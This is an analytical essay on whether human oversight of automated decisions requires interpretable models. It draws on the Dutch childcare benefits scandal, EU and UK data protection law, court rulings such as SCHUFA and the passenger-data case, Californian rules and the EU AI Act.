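# Human oversight of automated decisions as a reason to require interpretable models

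## The argument and its terms

Lenders, employers, benefit offices and courts use predictive models, which are programs that use patterns learned from past cases to turn facts about a person into a score, class or ranking. This output may decide the case automatically, or it may go to an official who can overrule it. Past cases reflect past discrimination, and a model that fits them well will tend to repeat it. Legislators, regulators and campaigners have therefore asked for human oversight of such decisions. Many of them also ask that the models be interpretable, meaning that a person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. They argue that people cannot oversee what they do not understand, and that people who do understand a model can find and stop discrimination in it.

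That reasoning combines claims about law, statistics and human behaviour, and some may be true while others are false. The claims are easier to distinguish in a real case.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state refunds part of what working or studying parents pay for childcare, from a third for high-income families to 96 percent for some low-income families. It pays in advance and settles up afterwards, so an error in an application can leave parents in debt. From 2011 the government pursued fraud in this scheme increasingly harshly. Tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, in some cases only because a signature was missing, and demanded repayments that were sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

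From 2013, the benefits office of the Dutch tax administration used a "risk classification model" to choose applications for manual checking. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the model and described how it worked in a July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* ("The processing of the nationality of childcare benefit applicants"). The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications to produce a scorecard, which gave points for each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the nursery. Each month the model used the scorecard to give every application a risk score between 0 and 1, and the hundred with the highest scores went to officials. A family on that list could wait longer for its money and would usually have to send in documents.

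One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. On the May 2018 scorecard, one value of this indicator was worth 8 points and the other minus 1. Not being Dutch raised the risk score, though the office's director said it could not produce a high score by itself.

The tax administration stated in writing that the officials who checked the selected applications did not know why the system had selected them. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) makes the same point but cites the same investigation, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence. It is good evidence because it rests on the administration's own account of its practice. The officials could see an applicant's nationality in the file, and they could check whether the application was correct by going through the data or ringing the parent. But they had no way to see that the system had selected a family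 partly for being foreign.

Amnesty International calls the model a black box, which its glossary defines as a system whose inputs and outputs people can view but whose internal workings are unknown. That describes the officials' position better than it describes the model. The investigators obtained eight scorecards, covering March 2016 to April 2019, and could see the nationality indicator in them. Whatever one thinks of the learning procedure that generated the points, the office scored applications with a points table, which it did not show to the people who reviewed the results. A duty to tell reviewers what had raised a score would have changed more in that office than a law requiring interpretable models, which might have changed little.

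Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the model treated people differently by nationality without an objective justification. Entitlement depended on lawful residence, and many people without Dutch citizenship had the same right to the benefit as citizens, so the office could have used an indicator that tracked entitlement more closely. The authority did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination. Amnesty International goes further and calls the practice racial profiling, because it considers nationality a component of ethnicity. The government replied to Amnesty that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor, which is hard to reconcile with the scorecards. The reply also fits poorly with the government's earlier position, because the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior finance minister, recalled in a letter to parliament having endorsed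 the data protection authority's conclusions. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million, partly for the nationality indicator.

Amnesty describes the model as a small but important part of the affair, alongside harsh recovery rules and officials who refused to tell parents what they had done wrong.

### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument for interpretable models runs as follows.

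1. Decisions that may discriminate should be under human oversight.
2. An overseer can correct a decision only if able to tell when it is wrong.
3. Telling this requires understanding the model.
4. Someone who understands the model can recognise discrimination.
5. Having recognised it, that person will correct it.

The conclusion is that the law should require interpretability.

People who make the argument often stop after premise 3, because by then the conclusion feels secure. It is not. Premises 2 and 3 both say what an overseer cannot do without. Write C for "the overseer corrects the discriminatory decision", T for "the overseer can tell that it is wrong" and U for "the overseer understands the model". The two premises then say:

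C → T → U

It follows that without understanding there is no correction. Nothing follows about what happens once understanding is there. A reviewer who cannot read Dutch cannot check a Dutch application, but teaching reviewers Dutch does not make them check it. To get from understanding to correction one needs arrows in the other direction, and premises 4 and 5 supply them. With R for "the overseer recognises the discrimination":

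U → R → C

In practice, each of these arrows holds only to some degree. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an interpretability rule leads every reviewer to understand the model, that reviewers who understand it recognise half of the discriminatory decisions they review, and that they correct 40% of those they recognise. The rule then leads reviewers to correct 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or one in five, of the discriminatory decisions. The gain is smaller if premise 3 is false and reviewers or others could have caught some of those decisions without understanding the model. This calculation also leaves out false alarms, where a reviewer sees discrimination that is not there and changes a sound decision.

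So premises 1 to 3 make interpretability at most a necessary condition of something worth having. If they are true, a government that insists on human oversight cannot use models that no one understands, and it may sensibly require interpretability along with whatever else oversight needs. But a rule that requires interpretability alone will reduce discrimination only as far as premises 4 and 5 hold.

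The Dutch affair supports the first half of the argument better than the second. The officials at the end of the process could not object to a nationality indicator that they did not know about. Others did know about it, since the office kept the scorecards, yet it stayed in the model until October 2018. The only reason Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens records for its removal is that retraining had shown that it no longer helped to predict incorrect applications. Officials also searched by nationality without the model. Amnesty International recounts that, after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants who held it. That criterion was easy to understand, and the officials who applied it had chosen it themselves.

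The argument also has two smaller gaps. Its premises are about what a person understands, but its conclusion is about a property of models, and a model can be simple enough for anyone to follow even if no one has read it. The word "overseer" may also refer to different people at different points in the argument. The person with the power to correct a decision is often a caseworker looking at a single file, while the person best placed to recognise a pattern of discrimination may be an investigator who has thousands of files but no power over any individual case.

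### How the argument developed

Goodman and Flaxman (2016) gave an influential early version of the argument in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, written for machine-learning researchers shortly after the EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The title's claim that the regulation creates such a right was soon disputed, for instance in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), but the case for explanations does not depend on whether the claim is correct.

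Goodman and Flaxman begin with discrimination. Under the preamble to the regulation, organisations should prevent discriminatory effects when they process sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin. Read narrowly, this rule covers only models that use the sensitive data directly, which makes it ineffective because a postcode can carry much of the same information. Read broadly, it covers every input that correlates with sensitive data, which makes it infeasible because removing all such inputs may leave a useless model, and in a large dataset nobody can be sure of finding them all. They infer from this dilemma that any remedy requires understanding how discrimination arises in practice, and that this calls for explanations humans can follow. In their view, a minimal explanation would let someone answer questions such as whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to a minority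 applicant.

The last step needs more support, as a simulation in the same paper shows. Goodman and Flaxman generated datasets of 500 white and non-white borrowers, all with the same 95 percent chance of repaying. Their hypothetical lender approves a loan only if the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the applicant's probability of repayment is above 90 percent. White applicants always get loans, but non-white applicants get none when they make up less than 30 percent of the population, because the small sample leaves the lender too uncertain about them. Someone who read only the estimated effect of race on repayment would see little wrong, since race has no true effect on repayment. The disparity comes from the sample size and the lender's rule. Someone who understood the whole procedure could work this out, but comparing approvals between the two groups reveals the disparity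 immediately, and Goodman and Flaxman present it that way.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the clearest statement of premise 4. They define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. They argue that some goals cannot be fully specified. For example, no one can list in advance every factor that might make a credit scoring system discriminatory. Interpretability is then a "popular fallback", because if a system's reasoning can be explained, people can check whether it is sound. They therefore see no need for interpretability when a system's errors have no serious consequences or when long study and use have shown the system to be reliable.

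Doshi-Velez and Kim make two further points that weaken the simple version of the argument. First, they suggest that finding bias may call for an understanding of the model's general patterns, while the reasons for a single decision serve to justify that decision to someone. A reviewer who receives reasons case by case may therefore have the wrong kind of understanding for finding bias. Second, they treat the benefit of explanations as something to measure, and they include less discrimination among the results that an experiment with real users could look for. They thus leave premises 4 and 5 open as empirical questions, which is more careful than much of the policy writing on the subject.

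Others doubted that "interpretable" had a settled meaning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that standard measures such as accuracy give little assurance that a model does not discriminate by race, so demands for fairness often become demands for interpretable models. But researchers used the word for several different properties. It could mean that a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, that each input and weight has an intuitive meaning, or that mathematicians can prove how the training procedure behaves. It could also refer to explanations that accompany a prediction without revealing how the model produced it. A model can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, the training of a linear model with thousands of inputs is well understood, but the model is too large for a person to work through. Lipton therefore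 denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable just because of their type. Even a weight that looks intuitive can mislead. Vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes age. A statute that requires "interpretable" models without saying which property it means leaves most of the requirement undefined.

People still make this argument despite these doubts. Amnesty International argued in 2021 that no one can meaningfully oversee an opaque system, so governments should not use black boxes for high-risk purposes such as detecting benefit fraud. A milder version appears in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, which the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published on 14 September 2026. The committee says that AI systems are opaque, so it is unclear why they produce their results, and that people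 often do not know an AI system is affecting them. It holds that both facts make harm more likely, and that the risks are particularly acute for groups such as Black and Minority Ethnic people. One of its examples is the profiling of prisoners. Its summary recommends a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses. The claim that opacity makes harm more likely is weaker than Amnesty's and easier to defend, but it still depends on there being someone who would see the harm and act on it if the system were clear.

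### Terms

An *automated decision* is a decision about a person that a model's output wholly or largely determines, such as a bank's system refusing a credit card application within seconds. Amnesty International uses the term only for decisions with no human involvement and calls the others semi-automated. The wider sense fits the argument better because it includes decisions by officials who look at the output, and the argument is largely about them. *Human oversight* is any arrangement in which people can monitor a model and change or stop what follows from its outputs, as when a bank can suspend its scoring program after complaints.

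The *reviewer* sees individual outputs and decides whether to accept them, like the Dutch official with a list of selected applications. An *override* is a reviewer's decision to depart from the output, for example by granting a loan that the model would refuse. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, as when a caseworker signs a refusal without opening the file. The *affected person* is the person the decision is about, such as the parent who applied for the benefit. An *auditor* examines a model across many decisions, from inside or outside the organisation that uses it. The data protection investigators who examined the eight scorecards were auditors in this sense.

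*Interpretability*, the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, varies from model to model and from person to person. A clerk can follow a table of parking charges but not a neural network with a million weights. A model is *interpretable by design* if it is simple enough to read directly, like a short points table. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of an output that a separate method produces afterwards, such as a second program's list of the main factors behind a refusal. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, says that earlier reviews failed to distinguish these two approaches. The distinction matters because only a post-hoc explanation can misdescribe the model. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually did. An explanation that cites income when the postcode decided the case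 is unfaithful.

*Direct discrimination*, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin, for example by deducting points from women who apply for a job. *Indirect discrimination*, or disparate impact in US law, means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification, such as a minimum height for an office job. A *proxy* is an unprotected input that correlates with a protected characteristic, as a postcode may with ethnic origin. The postcode may also help predict default, which is one reason why deleting proxies is not a simple solution. *Outcome testing* means comparing a model's decisions or errors across groups without looking at how the model works, for instance by counting the loans that men and women receive.

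Interpretability also differs from disclosing a model's source code and from disclosing that a model is in use. Goodman and Flaxman, following the sociologist Jenna Burrell, point out that most people could do nothing with the code, and that even experts struggle to translate the mathematics of a large model into human reasoning. Conversely, a bank can keep a simple points table secret from the public while its own staff understand it perfectly. A letter telling applicants that a computer has scored them gives them something to ask about, but doesn't explain how the computer reached the score. The Joint Committee on Human Rights rightly lists people's ignorance that AI is in use as a separate problem from the opacity of the systems.

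A small invented case lets readers test the premises one at a time. A lender scores applicants with a points table that does not include sex as an input. Everyone starts with 60 points. The table adds 20 for a high income, and subtracts 30 for high debt and 40 for a career gap of over a year. The lender approves applications that score 50 or more.

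## What counts as human oversight

This lender never lends to anyone with a career gap of over a year. Even with a high income and little debt, such an applicant gets 60 + 20 − 40 = 40 points. If women take most of the long career gaps, a lender using this table will tend to refuse women more often than men.

Premise 1 calls for human oversight of decisions like these. The lender could arrange it in at least four ways, which give different people different powers.

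### Kinds of oversight

A loan officer could approve each of the program's decisions before the applicant hears the result. The officer sees one file at a time and can help individual applicants, such as a well-paid engineer who returned to work last year after a long parental leave. Alternatively, the program could send out refusals unchecked, and an officer could review them on request. This officer would have fewer files, more time for each, and perhaps a letter from the applicant explaining the gap in employment. But applicants who do not ask for a review would not get one, and people who do not know that a program scored them have little reason to ask.

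A manager could also monitor the running system, tracking weekly approval rates and suspending the program or changing its settings when something looks wrong. Or the lender's board could decide whether to use the points table, and remove the line on career gaps before the program scores anyone. A legislature exercises the same kind of oversight when it bans a type of system.

Not everyone would call all of this oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence how the system runs or what it causes. This includes reversing faulty decisions and adjusting settings, but not engineering decisions or merely monitoring performance. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how the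 EU's own institutions handle personal data, concentrates on real-time oversight because an operator can still step in before an output takes effect. But the EDPS also wants institutions to review systems before anyone uses them, and holds that governments should prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights instead of leaving reviewers to correct them.

Premise 1 is too vague to be much use until someone specifies the kind of oversight. Case-by-case approval works better for correcting occasional mistakes than for correcting bad rules. The line on career gaps affects every applicant who has one. An officer who reversed all of these refusals would in effect abolish the line, and if only some officers did so, applicants with identical records would get different answers depending on who handled their file. Review may also come too late. The EDPS gives the example of officers who arrest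 and search people picked out by a system, then release them after looking at the case.

Premise 2, that an overseer can correct a decision only if able to tell when it is wrong, is true of the officer who approves cases, apart from lucky guesses. It is not quite true of the manager, who can suspend a program after seeing that it approves 70 percent of men and 50 percent of women, without knowing which refusals were wrong, or even whether any were. A board can also reject a system because nobody can tell whether its decisions are sound. Amnesty International is asking for this last kind of oversight when it asks governments not to use black boxes to detect benefit fraud. Overseers therefore need only a good reason to distrust a system to stop or reject it, even if they can't identify which of its decisions are wrong.

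### Four conditions

Sterz and her colleagues, who come from computer science, law, psychology and philosophy, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They identify four conditions a person must meet to do this reliably.

- *Causal power*: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot might need a stop button. For a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard its recommendations. A button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option".
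- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how to intervene and what an intervention would lead to.
- *Self-control*: the person can decide on any of the available courses of action and then carry it out.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to the interests of others.

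According to Sterz and colleagues, oversight is effective if and only if the overseer meets all four conditions. The first three together also make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so an organisation that withholds any of them from its reviewers cannot fairly blame those reviewers afterwards. Reviewers may sense this themselves. In an experiment with a simulated drone crash, described in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

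Despite the "if and only if", the definitions are nearly circular, because they require "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions for oversight to be effective. Sterz and colleagues accept this vagueness, reasoning that different settings need different amounts of each. The conditions are more useful as a checklist. Sterz and colleagues sort sixteen factors by the conditions they help or hinder, and acknowledge that parts of this sorting still need empirical research. Training can help with all four conditions. Understandable systems, which include both transparent algorithms and separate explanations, help only with epistemic access, as do inputs and outputs in a form that people can grasp.

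Interpretability does not guarantee even epistemic access. A loan officer may know the points table by heart but have 240 files to get through in an eight-hour day, which leaves two minutes for each. The officer can see at once that a career gap took 40 points off an applicant's score. To judge whether the refusal was wrong, however, the officer also needs facts that the table leaves out, such as the reason for the gap and how secure the applicant's present job is, and finding them out might take a phone call. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure as an obstacle to epistemic access and, in extreme cases, to causal power.

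Some advisers in Poland's public employment service lacked causal power even though they had formal authority to override an algorithm. According to EDPS, from 2014 to 2019 the algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories by factors such as age, education and work history, and the category determined how much support they got. In some offices, managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Advisers also had too much work and too little training, and the way the system presented its results made them hard to assess. A clearer system might have solved the last problem, but it would have done little for an adviser whose manager had forbidden overrides.

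Self-control fails most easily when nothing happens for a long time. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver, whose job was to supervise it, was watching a television show on her phone. An explanation of the car's software would not have helped, because she was not looking at the road. The same problem occurs in office work. Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias is especially likely when a system is reliable, because attending to other things is then rational, and that a long run without bad consequences can teach people to be careless. A reviewer may therefore be least alert when overseeing a good model, and so be inattentive when it does make an error.

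EDPS uses Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, to illustrate why fitting intentions matter. The scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax records and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many passed them on without proper review because management had set targets for the number of notices and cared less about their accuracy. EDPS says the staff had, at least in theory, both the power and the understanding to stop wrongful notices.

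Overseers can have bad intentions without being malicious. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who has to prevent unfairness in hiring and also invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. Even a sensible-looking safeguard can give overseers the wrong intentions. Requiring reviewers to explain every override in writing may make them more careful, but it may also lead them to let a doubtful output stand, since agreeing with the system requires no report.

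### How the law separates real from nominal review

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Of the kinds of oversight above, human approval of each case therefore takes a decision outside the rule, and human review on request is a safeguard for decisions within it.

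Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so its scope depends largely on what counts as human involvement. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An employee who only clicks "confirm" therefore does not take a decision outside Article 22. It is less clear whether the article applies when a bank's staff make the decision themselves but almost always follow a score bought from another company.

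In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a lender's use of an automated credit score (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given the lender a poor score for an applicant, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked about the score, SCHUFA disclosed it and explained in general terms how it calculated such scores, but kept the weights of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in the law, because the lender usually could not explain the score, and the agency, which could, would not count as having made a decision.

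The judgment makes the score's influence on the decision matter more than whether a person was present. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. But the judgment leaves open how much influence counts as strong, so a lender whose officers depart from the score in one case out of five has reason to be unsure whether the judgment applies to it.

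In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under the same article. France's authority, the CNIL, had received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, but the Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority found that Uber had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* adds that the conduct dates from 2018 to 2022, that Uber had also told drivers too little about these decisions, and that the company has since stopped the violations and has appealed. According to a news report on Euronext,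 Uber maintains that it never automated permanent removals.

The size of the fine shows that Article 22 can be expensive to ignore, but the case was legally easy on the authorities' version of the facts, in which no human reviewed the decisions. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the Dutch authority's deputy chair said, as quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Nobody therefore had to decide how much review is enough. An earlier dispute came closer to that question. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal criticised the human review that Uber did carry out before dismissing drivers, as *Uber fined €584,000 in robo-firing case for lack of transparency* mentions, and considered it little more than symbolic.

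On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. A decision is now solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, says in *Meaningful human involvement* that the involvement must be active and that a token gesture or "rubber stamp" does not count.

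The same reform also made automation easier. Article 22B restricts significant automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin or health. Organisations may make other significant automated decisions if they have a lawful basis and follow Article 22C, which requires them to inform people and to let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Article 22D allows ministers to specify in regulations what counts as meaningful human involvement. Neither sex nor a career gap is sensitive data under Article 22B, so the lender with the points table could probably refuse applicants automatically, as long as it offered the Article 22C safeguards. For decisions like these, British law now relies mainly on human review on request, which doesn't help people who don't request it.

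One of California's two sets of rules, its privacy regulations, imposes duties such as notice and a right to opt out when a business uses technology to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making in significant decisions. Businesses must comply from January 2027, according to Sourcepoint (2025), a privacy software company. Human involvement takes a decision outside these duties if it meets a test quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

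This test comes closer than the European ones to requiring understanding, but it concerns the output, and a person can know how to interpret an output without knowing how the model produced it. A loan officer may know that a score of 40 means a one-in-eight risk of default, and that scores are less reliable for recent immigrants, without knowing that career gaps affect the score. To address this, some commenters on the draft proposed that reviewers also consider a thorough description of the system's decision-making logic, which the developer would have to supply. The California Privacy Protection Agency rejected the proposal, as its replies in *FSOR Appendix B* show. Of the four conditions, the regulations cover causal power and part of epistemic access, but not self-control or intentions.

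The other Californian rule is SB 947, a law on disciplining and dismissing employees. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on one, it must have a person corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, colleagues' reviews or interviews with witnesses. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

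SB 947 requires the reviewer to check the model's conclusion against the evidence, as the Dutch benefits officials could do by phoning a parent, but not to understand the model. This is a sensible way to catch factual errors, but it is a weaker protection against discrimination because the employer may choose to corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. Suppose prejudiced passengers give lower ratings to drivers with foreign accents, and a system flags one of these drivers for a low average. A reviewer could corroborate the output by looking up the ratings and confirming the average, without detecting the prejudice behind them.

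### The objection from the nominal reviewer

A rule that applies only to solely automated decisions gives organisations a reason to add a person to the process, and the easiest way to do so is to add someone who approves every output. Critics of the Californian regulations made this objection when the agency narrowed its definition from technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions to technology that "substantially replaces" them. They argued that the change treats any process with minimal human involvement as risk-free, even though people tend to rely too much on automated systems. Some added that businesses had already used this strategy to get around a New York City law on hiring software.

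The California Privacy Protection Agency replied that a business cannot "self-certify" its way out of the rules, since the test depends on what the reviewer actually does. When critics also asked for a rule that reviewers must have enough time and resources, the agency answered that the duty to analyse the output already requires this. That reading is reasonable, but the text of the test mentions only authority, and a business that gives its reviewers two minutes per file will probably read it differently. In Europe, the SCHUFA judgment provides another reply, because a nominal reviewer later in the process changes nothing if the score is itself the decision. The EDPS would similarly have organisations presume that a system is automated wherever operators rely heavily on its recommendations.

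All of these replies require someone to find out whether a review was real, which is difficult from the outside. The obvious measure is how often reviewers agree with the system. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed it in 95 percent of cases. The EDPS rightly treats this figure only as a reason to ask questions. If a system gets 50 cases in 1,000 wrong, a perfect reviewer overrides those 50 and agrees with the system 95 percent of the time. A reviewer who overrides 50 cases at random has the same agreement rate, but on average catches only two or three of the errors (50 × 0.05 = 2.5) and reverses about 47 correct decisions. To tell these reviewers apart, an auditor needs to know which of the system's decisions were wrong.

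Lawmakers can also reduce the incentive to add a nominal reviewer. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains that Colorado's privacy law covers decisions with human review or human involvement as well as solely automated ones. The duties in SB 947 likewise continue after a person has looked at the case, and in a dispute the employer must prove that it met them or did not rely primarily on the system. This seems better than the all-or-nothing line of Article 22, under which even an honest and careful review means the affected person loses that article's right to contest the decision.

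### What EDPS thinks people get wrong

EDPS lists twelve assumptions about oversight that it considers mistaken or too optimistic. Two are about the technology: that systems will operate only under the conditions their designers foresaw, and that they will hand unusual cases over to a person. Three are about the people in charge: that they know what to do, are able to do it, and have fitting intentions. The other seven are about how people and systems work together. They include the beliefs that automation does not influence human judgment, that operators have the authority and means to override, that a person and a machine together do better than either alone, and that oversight can make up for a defective system. EDPS also rejects the idea that human supervision stops a decision from being automated. It stresses that it is not interpreting the law, so the list has no legal force. It supports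 most of the points with single cases, which show that an assumption can fail but not how often it does.

The list includes the assumption that transparency and explanations improve oversight, which bears directly on the argument for interpretable models. EDPS accepts that explanations can help people understand how a system generally works. But it worries that they mostly describe routine decisions and may not reveal when the system cannot handle a case, which is when a reviewer is most needed. A coherent explanation may then make people trust an output they should have questioned. EDPS cites an experiment in which clinicians chose worse treatments when incorrect recommendations came with simple explanations.

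Yet the same paper recommends that systems be explainable. It says models that are interpretable by design have clear advantages for decisions such as credit scoring, where reviewers have no natural standard of their own, and claims that these models "naturally facilitate effective human oversight". The two views are compatible, since explainability may be useful without being enough. But EDPS cites no experiment for the claim about interpretable models, and its warning about explanations could apply to them as well. The officer who can read every line of the points table may trust it more for that reason, and never ask why a career gap should take 40 points off an applicant's score.

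## What the law requires people to understand

In a case about airline passengers, the EU's highest court came close to adopting the argument for interpretable models. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send booking data about everyone who flies into or out of the EU to a national office called a passenger information unit. The data include names, itineraries, contact details, means of payment and baggage. Before each flight arrives or departs, the unit's computers may compare the data with databases of wanted people, and may also test them against "pre-determined criteria" meant to pick out travellers with possible links to terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's law on passenger data. The country's Constitutional Court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the directive respected fundamental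 rights.

### Air passengers and unexplained matches

On 21 June 2022, in case C-817/19, the CJEU (2022) upheld the directive, but only after reading several limits into it. One limit, in paragraph 194, rules out self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review" the assessment process, in particular the criteria and their weights. The court reasons that criteria are not "pre-determined" if a system can rewrite them.

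In paragraph 195, the court gives another reason, which is that artificial intelligence is opaque, so it might be impossible to understand why a program flagged a particular passenger. Human review of the matches could then become redundant, presumably because an official who cannot learn the reason for a match has little to judge it by. Passengers might also lose their right to an effective remedy in court, which Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees. The court particularly mentions using this right to challenge a result as discriminatory.

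This applies premise 3, that telling when a decision is wrong requires understanding the model, to the affected person as well as the overseers. Including the affected person strengthens premise 5, which assumes that whoever recognises discrimination will correct it. That assumption is doubtful for an official with a quota but more plausible for a passenger with a lawyer. It does not strengthen premise 4, because a passenger who learns that a late booking and a cash payment triggered the match still does not know who else those criteria flag.

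The court had a practical reason to insist on human review. According to a European Commission document it cites, at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be wrong matches when an official checked them individually. The court concludes that the system's suitability for fighting crime essentially depends on this checking. If officials agreed with 95 percent of the matches, as Spanish police did with VioGén, most of the people they passed on would have been flagged by mistake.

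An official must therefore review every match individually, without automated means, before the unit passes it on. The unit may not send a match to the police if the official finds no reasonable suspicion against the person or has reason to believe that the result is discriminatory. Member states must give officials clear rules and objective criteria for this review, and the units must document it so that others can check it later. If the official's conclusion differs from the automated result, the police must give preference to the official's conclusion.

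Checking for discrimination is the harder part of this job. The directive bans criteria based on characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion and health, and the court extends the ban to indirect discrimination, where neutral criteria in practice put people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage. An official cannot see such a disadvantage in a single match, and could find it only by knowing the criteria and how they had worked across many passengers. The court has therefore in effect given reviewers part of an auditor's task.

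The passenger must be able to understand the workings of the criteria and programs well enough to decide whether to go to court, but the authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. Once there is a court case, the judges and, unless state security is at risk, the passenger must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and how the program works. The unit's data protection officer must have access to the criteria and databases, and the national supervisory authority may inspect them.

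It is unclear how much machine learning the ruling forbids. Read literally, paragraph 194 allows a model that analysts train on past cases, approve, and then freeze until the next review, because the model does not modify itself. But if the model is a neural network with a million weights, there may be no way to find out why it flagged someone, and the worry in paragraph 195 applies in full. Conversely, paragraph 194 forbids a points table that adjusts its own points every night, although anyone could read the table in the morning and see why it had flagged a passenger.

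The court treats systems that change without human approval as if they were always the same systems that people cannot understand. It also doesn't say whether a post-hoc explanation of a match would be enough. The narrower reading, that the court bans only self-modifying systems, seems to me better supported by the text, because the court derives the ban from the word "pre-determined" and brings in opacity afterwards.

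That reading also limits what the case means for other fields, because no law obliges a lender to score people by pre-determined criteria. The point about remedies could apply more widely, since Article 47 protects anyone who relies on a right under EU law.

### The EU AI Act

In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its requirements concern "high-risk" systems. Some of these are built into products such as medical devices. Others are standalone systems used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The Act calls a company that develops a system and puts it on the market a *provider*, and an organisation that uses one a *deployer*. For example, a firm that develops and sells credit-scoring software is a provider, and a bank that uses it is a deployer.

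Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Each system must come with instructions, which, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 13*, include its purpose, accuracy, limitations and risks, and the measures for human oversight. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable", which implies a lawful system may have no such ability. When appropriate, they must report how well the system performs for specific groups of people. A bank worried about discrimination might learn more from those figures than from an explanation of a single score.

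The recitals, which are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, go further. They are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 72, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 72*, responds to concerns about opacity. Under it, high-risk systems should be designed so that deployers can understand how the systems work, which is more than interpreting their output. A loan officer who knows that a score of 40 means a one-in-eight risk of default can interpret the output without knowing how the program calculated it.

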